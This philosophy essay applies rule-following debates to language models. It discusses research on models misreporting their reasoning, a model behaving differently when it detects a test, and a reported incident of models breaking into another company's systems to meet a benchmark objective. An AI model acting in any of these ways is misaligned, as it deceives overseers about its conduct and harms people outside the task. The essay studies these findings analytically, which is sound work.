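Adding other people puts a standard outside Iris, so what she would steadily say can differ from what is correct. Broome uses the community this way in his reading of Wittgenstein. Iris's own steady disposition fixes the rule as she understands it, while the objective rule comes from the steady dispositions of people in general, which mostly converge. But nothing outside the whole community could show that it was steadily mistaken.

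### Which regularity?

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language, argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that correctness cannot be derived from any sort of regularity. Suppose Iris answers "125" every time except once, when she says "124". That answer breaks the regularity of giving the sum, but it fits another regularity that includes the exception, as Emma's slip on her fortieth attempt did. Brandom calls this gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit a party, because we can always define a regularity so that it includes a given act.

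Corrections can't by themselves settle which pattern in people's behaviour matters, because correcting is also behaviour. The teacher may seem to show which pattern matters by crossing out "124" and leaving the other answers alone, but teachers sometimes cross out the wrong thing. To say that a correction was itself mistaken, we have to choose among the regularities in correcting. Brandom adds that only the individual members of a community literally give verdicts, and each of them can be wrong.

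The dispositionalist can reply that Iris's slip, like the wire's failure, has a cause of its own, such as tiredness, and that she would cross out the "124" herself if she went over her work. A mistaken correction might be one that the teacher would take back after more checking, so we need only people whose corrections eventually stop changing, not an endless series of correctors. This reply deals with the gerrymandered pattern in Iris's answers, but not with a mistake that would survive all the checking anyone is disposed to do, and Brandom wants to leave room for such mistakes.

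Brandom concludes that we have to describe the practice in normative terms from the start. People treat one another as *committed* to certain things by what they say, and as *entitled* or not entitled to say it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people create these norms by treating one another in this way. When Iris says that 68 + 57 is 125, she commits herself to saying that 125 − 57 is 68. If someone challenges her, she can show that she is entitled to her answer by showing her working.

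But it is doubtful that norms described in this way single out addition either. The entry notes an objection that Brandom's speakers only make noises they ought or ought not to make in response to other noises, and that a pattern of oughts, like a pattern of behaviour, can fit more than one interpretation. If Iris ought to say "125" when she hears "68 + 57", she ought to say it whether "+" stands for addition or skaddition. So the objection that defeats simple regularity accounts also threatens Brandom's, and a dispositionalist isn't obviously worse off than he is.

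### Telling the pupils apart

If the teacher asks only for sums in the table and neither pupil makes a mistake, their answers won't help her tell them apart. She needs sums for which the table has the wrong entry or no entry.

If Iris's acceptance of a rule explains her answers, as Boghossian requires, it should also explain her answers to new sums. Asked for 368 + 457, she will say "825", while Josh, who has only memorised a table, will have no answer. He could learn a bigger table, but it would soon become too big to learn. A table for numbers of up to *n* digits needs 10²ⁿ entries, which is a million for three digits and a hundred billion billion for ten. Iris needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a way of carrying. If the teacher tells the class to add without carrying, Iris can switch to "715" and make the same change in every other sum, whereas Josh would need a new table.

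These tests show that Iris has a method, but a calculator also has a method, so they don't show that the rule is her reason for saying "125". To find that out, the teacher can ask her why she said it. Wright thinks a thinker's own account of her reasons is very good evidence of what they are, but that the account isn't what makes them her reasons. Josh might have memorised some explanations along with his table, so the teacher should ask questions he can't have prepared for, such as which steps would change if the 57 became a 67.

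On Broome's account, we should look at how the pupils check their answers. Suppose whoever copied out Josh's table mistakenly wrote 135 beside 68 + 57. Josh says "135". He recalls the entry again, looks it up, and gets 135 both times, so the answer seems right to him, and by his own rule it is. The table has 125 beside 57 + 68, but that doesn't bother him. If Iris ever said "135", she could take away 57, find 78 where she expected 68, and withdraw her answer. The pupils might give the same first answer, but they would respond differently as soon as someone gave them a reason to doubt it.

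Kripke's agreement test separates the pupils less quickly. Their answers agree with everybody else's, so the teacher may say that both of them mean plus until she asks for a sum outside the table or one of them slips. The kind of slip matters, because Iris is likely to forget a carry or miscount by one, while Josh is more likely to give the entry from the next row or mix up two entries that sound alike, and his mistakes won't look like mistakes in adding. On Brandom's view, the teacher should also look at what the pupils do with their answers. If a coat costs £120 and each pupil has £68 in one pocket and £57 in the other, Iris knows that she can buy it, but Josh can say "125" without knowing whether he can.

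Suppose Josh finds out that his entries are sums. He learns to count on his fingers when he is in doubt, discovers the misprint and corrects it. The next time the teacher asks for 68 + 57, he still recalls the answer from his table, but now he would give up the entry if it weren't the sum.

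## When does a language model comply because compliance is correct?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model first on vast amounts of human writing, then on examples of good replies and ratings of replies, so that it usually continues a question with a helpful answer.

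Suppose a shop uses such a model to chat with customers and instructs it never to give out anyone's address. When people ask for one, the model nearly always refuses. It may refuse because the instruction requires it to, much as Iris says "125" because adding requires it. Or it may just tend to refuse, like Josh reciting his table before he knew the entries were sums. This difference matters to the shop because a mere tendency might not extend to requests nobody has tried yet.

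### Probabilities as dispositions

A model's output probabilities are dispositions in the same sense as salt's tendency to dissolve. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it calculates with, and these determine what the probabilities would be after any text short enough for the model to process. Nobody will ever type most of those texts, but the model still has dispositions for them. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make the same comparison in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, because both probabilities and dispositions support claims about what would happen in new cases.

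Suppose that after "68 + 57 =" a model gives "125" a probability of 97%, "115" 2%, and everything else 1%. We can predict that about 970 of its next thousand answers will be "125", but these probabilities don't make "115" a mistake. If "+" stood for addition without carrying, "115" would be correct, and the same probabilities would describe a model that is nearly always wrong. An engineer could also set the software to pick the most probable token every time. The model would then never answer "115", but the correct answer would be the same as before.

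A compliance rate measures how often a model's replies meet a standard, and whoever marks the replies chooses that standard. Suppose testers ask the shop's model for addresses in 100 different ways. It gives an address to the only two testers who claim to be couriers and refuses the other 98 requests. It complied 98% of the time with the shop's instruction not to give out addresses, but it complied every time with the rule "Give addresses only to people who say they are couriers". The replies are the same under both rules, and the model's tendencies don't determine which one the testers should use.

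Kripke's sceptic grants a speaker complete access to the facts about herself, which no real speaker has. Engineers come much closer to having it for a language model. They can run the model on the same text a thousand times, change one word and run it again, and inspect every number in its calculations. Barman and colleagues think that the sceptic can still ask how anyone knows that the model has a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. We can estimate how it will respond to texts like those we have tried, but the sceptic asks what entitles us to assume that the rest are like those.

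### Whose mistake is it?

Kripke discusses machines on pp. 32–35 of his 1982 book because a dispositionalist might hope to answer the sceptic by building one. She could say that by "+" she means whatever function her adding machine computes. If she has in mind the machine's program, the sceptic can reinterpret the program's instructions. If she has in mind the physical machine, it can take in only finitely many numbers, and it can break down when wires melt or gears slip.

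Kripke argues that whether a slipping gear is a malfunction depends on what the machine's designer intended, so we cannot identify malfunctions and set them aside by examining the machine alone. Another designer might have wanted the gear to slip at exactly that point, and for her purposes the same machine would be working perfectly. When an electrical fault made Carla's calculator display 135, that was a malfunction because the manufacturer had meant the calculator to add.

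This is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody designs the way it adds. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), such models aren't programmed directly but acquire strategies during training, and their developers find those strategies hard to decipher. The developers do intend certain results, but these can conflict with what the training rewards. Suppose someone who forgot to carry wrote "68 + 57 = 115" on a web page. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting human text, so it rewards continuing this page with "115", even though that answer is wrong by the standard the developers have in mind for an assistant.

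*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. The models were pursuing a narrow benchmark objective and chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen. Fenoglio compares this to *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The models' actions may have served the objective as written, but they crossed a boundary that people had set.

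A model's output can therefore be incorrect by a standard that the model itself doesn't hold, just as Josh's misprinted "135" is wrong by his teacher's rule even though it is correct by the rule he is following. Kripke's point about designers explains how a machine can make a mistake, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could also hold the standard and answer in order to meet it. The accounts that distinguish following a rule from conforming to it do so in terms of a reason, a pattern of checking or a place in a practice, and experiments on language models bear on all three.

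### Longer sums

Someone who has learned to add can add longer numbers by repeating the same steps. Barman and his coauthors tested whether this is true of language models. They further trained each of several small models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length. They then gave the models new sums, some within that length and others with numbers up to four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

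| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | Correct when 1–2 digits longer | Correct when 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Barman and colleagues see these results as a real case of the plus and quus problem. The models' answers match addition up to a certain length and then depart from it. If the models had learned the rule, the researchers would expect accuracy to decline gradually as memory or precision ran short, not collapse.

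But the models aren't like Josh either. A table for numbers of up to 15 digits would need about 10³⁰ entries, and Llama-3.2-1B trained on only 50,000 sums. To get 94% of new sums right, it must have some method that works on numbers that weren't in its training data, though the method seems to depend on how long the numbers are. The researchers also gave Qwen3-0.6B an extra signal showing which column each digit belonged to. The signal contained nothing about carrying, yet accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training rose from 0% to 34.2%. Part of the trouble was apparently losing track of the columns, as a person might when adding two 24-digit numbers written on one line. The researchers accept that they haven't fully separated trouble with representing long numbers from trouble with applying the rule.

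Even if a model had scored perfectly on sums of up to 24 digits, the sceptic would point out that it might still go wrong at 25. For this reason, Barman and his coauthors think that evaluators should also test whether a model can state a general rule and apply it to new cases. They used 214 pairs of word problems. In one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to express her income as (a − b − c) × d, then use its own formula to work out the income of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

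Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the second problems directly, getting 91.6% and 90.2% right. When they had to go through their own formulas, the larger model still got 86.9% right, but the smaller one got only 72.0%. This test is like asking Iris which steps would change if the 57 became a 67. It reveals something about a model's grasp of the problem that its answers alone don't.

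The researchers also enlarged the numbers until the biggest in each problem had 13 digits, and Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%. Most of the fall seems to come from the difficulty of calculating with huge numbers rather than applying the formulas, because the model scored almost the same, 45.3%, when the researchers gave it the second problem with the quantities already labelled and no formula.

A linguistic test gave a similar result to the sums. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct sequences of numbers and asked whether all of them were positive. To answer correctly, the model has to apply "all" in the same way however long the sequence is. They also told it to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones, so being given the rule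 wasn't enough for the model to apply it reliably.

None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, and the researchers had switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning for the word problems. A newer model, or one with a calculator, might well avoid these failures. It would then be better at addition, but that wouldn't show why it gave the right answers.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

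Researchers can investigate why a model gives an answer by looking at what happens inside it. Anthropic did this with one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers identified *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another and the output. They could also suppress or add a feature to see whether the output changed.

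The model adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once, rather than looking the sum up in a memorised table or carrying the 1. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, and the model answers "95".

But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Anthropic suggests that this mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such help.

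Wright treats a thinker's own account of her reasons as very good evidence of what they are. This model's account of this sum is poor evidence, because the carrying rule explains what the model wrote about its answer but not the answer itself. On Boghossian's conditions, the model wasn't following that rule when it produced "95".

The model could still have been following the rule for adding, which requires the sum but no particular way of finding it. A shopper who thinks "a bit over ninety, and it ends in 5" is adding, even if she later misreports her method as the one she learned at school. The study therefore counts more against the model's explanation of how it added than against the claim that it adds.

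The model also differs from Josh because it reuses its arithmetic, whereas Josh could say "125" without knowing whether he could afford a £120 coat. The model's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active when it predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. The text doesn't contain a sum, but the year should end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. Goodfire's later *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* similarly reports a general-purpose addition module in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which represents numbers as positions on circles. It introduces the module with the question of which month comes six months after August. However, Barman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, which found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics"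 and not with one general algorithm.

These findings are about what causes an answer, which testers can't learn from a compliance rate, but they don't answer Kripke's sceptic. Researchers label a feature as one for adding 6 and 9 because of when it has been active so far, and the sceptic can say that it is a feature for quadding. Anthropic also warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short texts, and that some of what it reveals may come from the researchers' tools rather than the model.

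### Written steps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. These written steps come first and could influence the answer, but they seem to be the model's reasons only in some cases. When Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude's written steps included a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had done it. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

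Barman and his coauthors checked written steps against answers on a larger scale. They gave models a rule for column addition and asked for every step, then the sum. At each step, the model had to add the last unused digit of each number and any carry, then write the new digit at the front of the answer so far. Qwen3-32B got 594 sums right, but only 28 of those answers followed from the steps it recorded. For 55,900 + 40,560, it put a 0 at the front at every step, which would have led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

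This is different from Ann, whose mistakes in the working produce mistakes in the answer. The model's working was mostly wrong and its answer was right, so something other than the working must have produced it. (The steps may still have helped in some way. For numbers of 20 digits or more, the model did better with the rule than without it.)

A model can also answer correctly without sound reasoning. In one test, models answered 500 yes-or-no geometry questions and were given the rule for each. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly but gave a sound derivation with its answer in only 17.6% of cases. Since guessing would get half of such questions right, many of its answers resemble Ben's guess of "125". Qwen3-32B answered only slightly more questions correctly, 62.0%, but gave sound derivations for nearly all its correct answers.

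If following a rule means acting for a reason, a model's stated reason may not be good evidence that it followed the rule. When the shop's model writes, "I must not share addresses, so I will decline," the sentence may describe what led to the refusal, or it may be the kind of sentence that usually comes before a refusal. Asking the model for a fuller explanation won't settle which, because the same doubt applies to the explanation. A better test would be to change the reasoning and see whether the refusal changes with it.

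### When the model can tell it is a test

Suppose the shop's model refuses to give out addresses whenever someone tests it. Its record fits both "Never give out an address" and "Never give out an address during a test". Like plus and quus, the two rules give the same result in every case anyone has checked. But the second rule is a more realistic rival than quus, because a model may be able to tell when someone is testing it.

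In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from a written specification that prohibits covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models in more than 180 settings that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

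Since the new settings were unlike the training, the models hadn't just memorised a list of approved replies. But they often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

A driver who slows down only near speed cameras isn't doing so because the speed limit requires it. But someone can behave differently when tested and still respect the rule. Iris might check her sums more carefully in an exam, but she also follows the rule for adding when she does her homework. We need to know whether the model would still avoid covert actions if it took itself to be unobserved. A low rate of covert actions in recognisable tests can't show this, however low it is. The models' habit of citing the specification doesn't show it either, since the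 reasons a model states may not be what causes its behaviour.

### Training on reasons

Developers could try to teach a model the reason for a rule as well as what it requires. To test whether this matters, they could train two copies of a model on the same refusals, explain to only one of them why the refusals are right, and compare how they handle requests that the training examples don't settle.

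Barman and his coauthors ran a small mathematical version of such a comparison. They trained small models from scratch to judge, after each number in a sequence, whether all the numbers so far were positive. One group learned only to give the answers. The other also learned to write down, at each step, the previous verdict, the new number and the updated verdict. The training sequences had up to 40 numbers and the test sequences up to 100. The models that learned the steps kept applying the rule on longer sequences than the others did, but their accuracy eventually collapsed too.

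A step in a calculation isn't quite a reason for following the rule, though, and a model can imitate steps as it imitates answers. *Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying the reason alone. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but with the user explaining that it was for a computer security class. That copy hardly ever gave such answers.

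Both copies learned to produce the same code, but they later behaved differently because the surrounding text had made the code appropriate in only one case. So what a model learns from an example can depend on the reason for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. This poses some difficulty for Fenoglio's argument that training on human ratings can't give a model the reasons behind them, because there is "nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". The explanation must have changed something inside the second copy. He can reply that this change is only a cause of later behaviour. The experiment doesn't refute that, since a reason mentioned in training might change what a model does without becoming the model's reason for doing it.

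### Correcting and being corrected

Fenoglio has a more general argument that a model doesn't follow rules at all, however well it behaves. In outline:

1. Following a rule requires a place in a practice in which people assess, correct and justify what one another do.
2. To have such a place, one must undertake commitments that others can challenge, and bear the consequences of failing to honour them.
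3. People assess a model's outputs, but the model undertakes no commitments and bears no consequences.
4. So a model's outputs may conform to a rule, but the model doesn't follow it.

Fenoglio takes line 2 from Brandom's account of commitments and entitlements. If a model's advice turns out to be false, the people who acted on it or offered it to the public have to answer for it. He thinks the same would be true of a more capable model, though people would be more tempted to forget it.

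An obvious reply is that people often correct language models. Raters prefer some answers to others, and developers adjust the weights accordingly. A chatbot can revise its answer when a user tells it that it forgot to carry the 1, and it can correct a user who makes the same mistake. Iris learned to add through very similar exchanges.

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguishes behaving as a norm requires (*norm conformance*) from treating the norm as a reason that one can offer, request and challenge (*norm participation*). He thinks that participation shows in how people repair misunderstandings. In one study he cites, about half of very young children's attempts to communicate led to some kind of repair. Adults also argue about the norms themselves. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for the purposes of import duty.

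Schlangen wrote that the language systems of his time could only conform. One of his examples is software that labels pictures, which may label most tigers correctly but can't be argued with when someone disagrees with a label. Today's chatbots defend their answers, ask what a user meant and retract statements, so they would be much closer to participating if participation required only these moves. But Schlangen also thinks that a system can't suffer the consequences of its commitments, and that the organisation using it must therefore take responsibility for them.

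Fenoglio would say the same about correction in training. Developers turn human judgements into a signal that changes the model, but this doesn't make the model a judge. Barman and his coauthors add that an evaluation checks a model against a fixed record of past verdicts, whereas other people can go on correcting a speaker.

How a model responds to correction also helps show why it complies. If a user insists that 68 + 57 is 115 and the model gives up its answer of 125, it has responded to a correction but hasn't shown that it follows the rule for adding. It matters whether the model accepts good corrections and resists bad ones. Iris would withdraw an answer after a recount, but not because a classmate shouted at her. A model that consistently made this distinction would be doing more than obeying users.

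Fenoglio wouldn't accept this as evidence that the model follows the rule. His criterion is that a system must hold a position in a practice, and he says that no evidence about behaviour could show that it does. He supports this with Kripke's claim that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to go on. But Kripke's argument applies to isolated people as well as isolated machines, so it can't by itself distinguish the two. The difference has to come from the practice, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a position in one.

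His criterion also has the odd consequence that if some future institution held only one of two exact copies of a model to account, only that copy might be following the rule, even if both refused the same request through the same internal process. The criterion makes sense if we want to know who is responsible for a refusal, but it is less helpful to the shop, which wants to know whether the model will refuse the next person who asks in a way nobody has thought of.

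### What would make the difference

Philosophers who disagree about rule-following would set different conditions for agreeing that the shop's model refuses because the instruction requires it.

A dispositionalist would look at what else the model is disposed to do. It should refuse whether or not it seems to be in a test, and whoever the user claims to be. If it gave out an address by mistake, it should treat a reminder of the instruction as a reason to stop, and it should not continue just because a user is impatient. If the shop withdrew the instruction and allowed customers to ask for addresses, the refusals should stop too. She would also want to know whether one mechanism explains this pattern, since a collection of separate habits could match it in every test and still depart from it elsewhere. For a model, she can take the standard of correctness from what the shop's owners intended,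 as Kripke does with machines. She can't use that standard to explain what the owners themselves meant by the instruction, so in their case she still has to say which dispositions set the standard.

A defender of the justificatory thesis would need more than this pattern, because a system could show all of it while producing refusals without a reason, as Dora might have produced the right sums. The model's grasp of the instruction would have to give it a reason to refuse, and if justification is internalist, the model would have to be aware of that reason. Written reasoning that cites the instruction would count as evidence only if it led to the refusal. Even then, the defender could ask whether the model was aware of anything, which none of these experiments was designed to test.

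A practice theorist would ask whether the model can answer for what it does. Schlangen would look at whether the model can, in conversation, give the instruction as its reason, defend its reading of the instruction and admit when it has misapplied it. Fenoglio would ask who bears the consequences when something goes wrong. For example, if the model gives out an address, the customer will complain to the shop.
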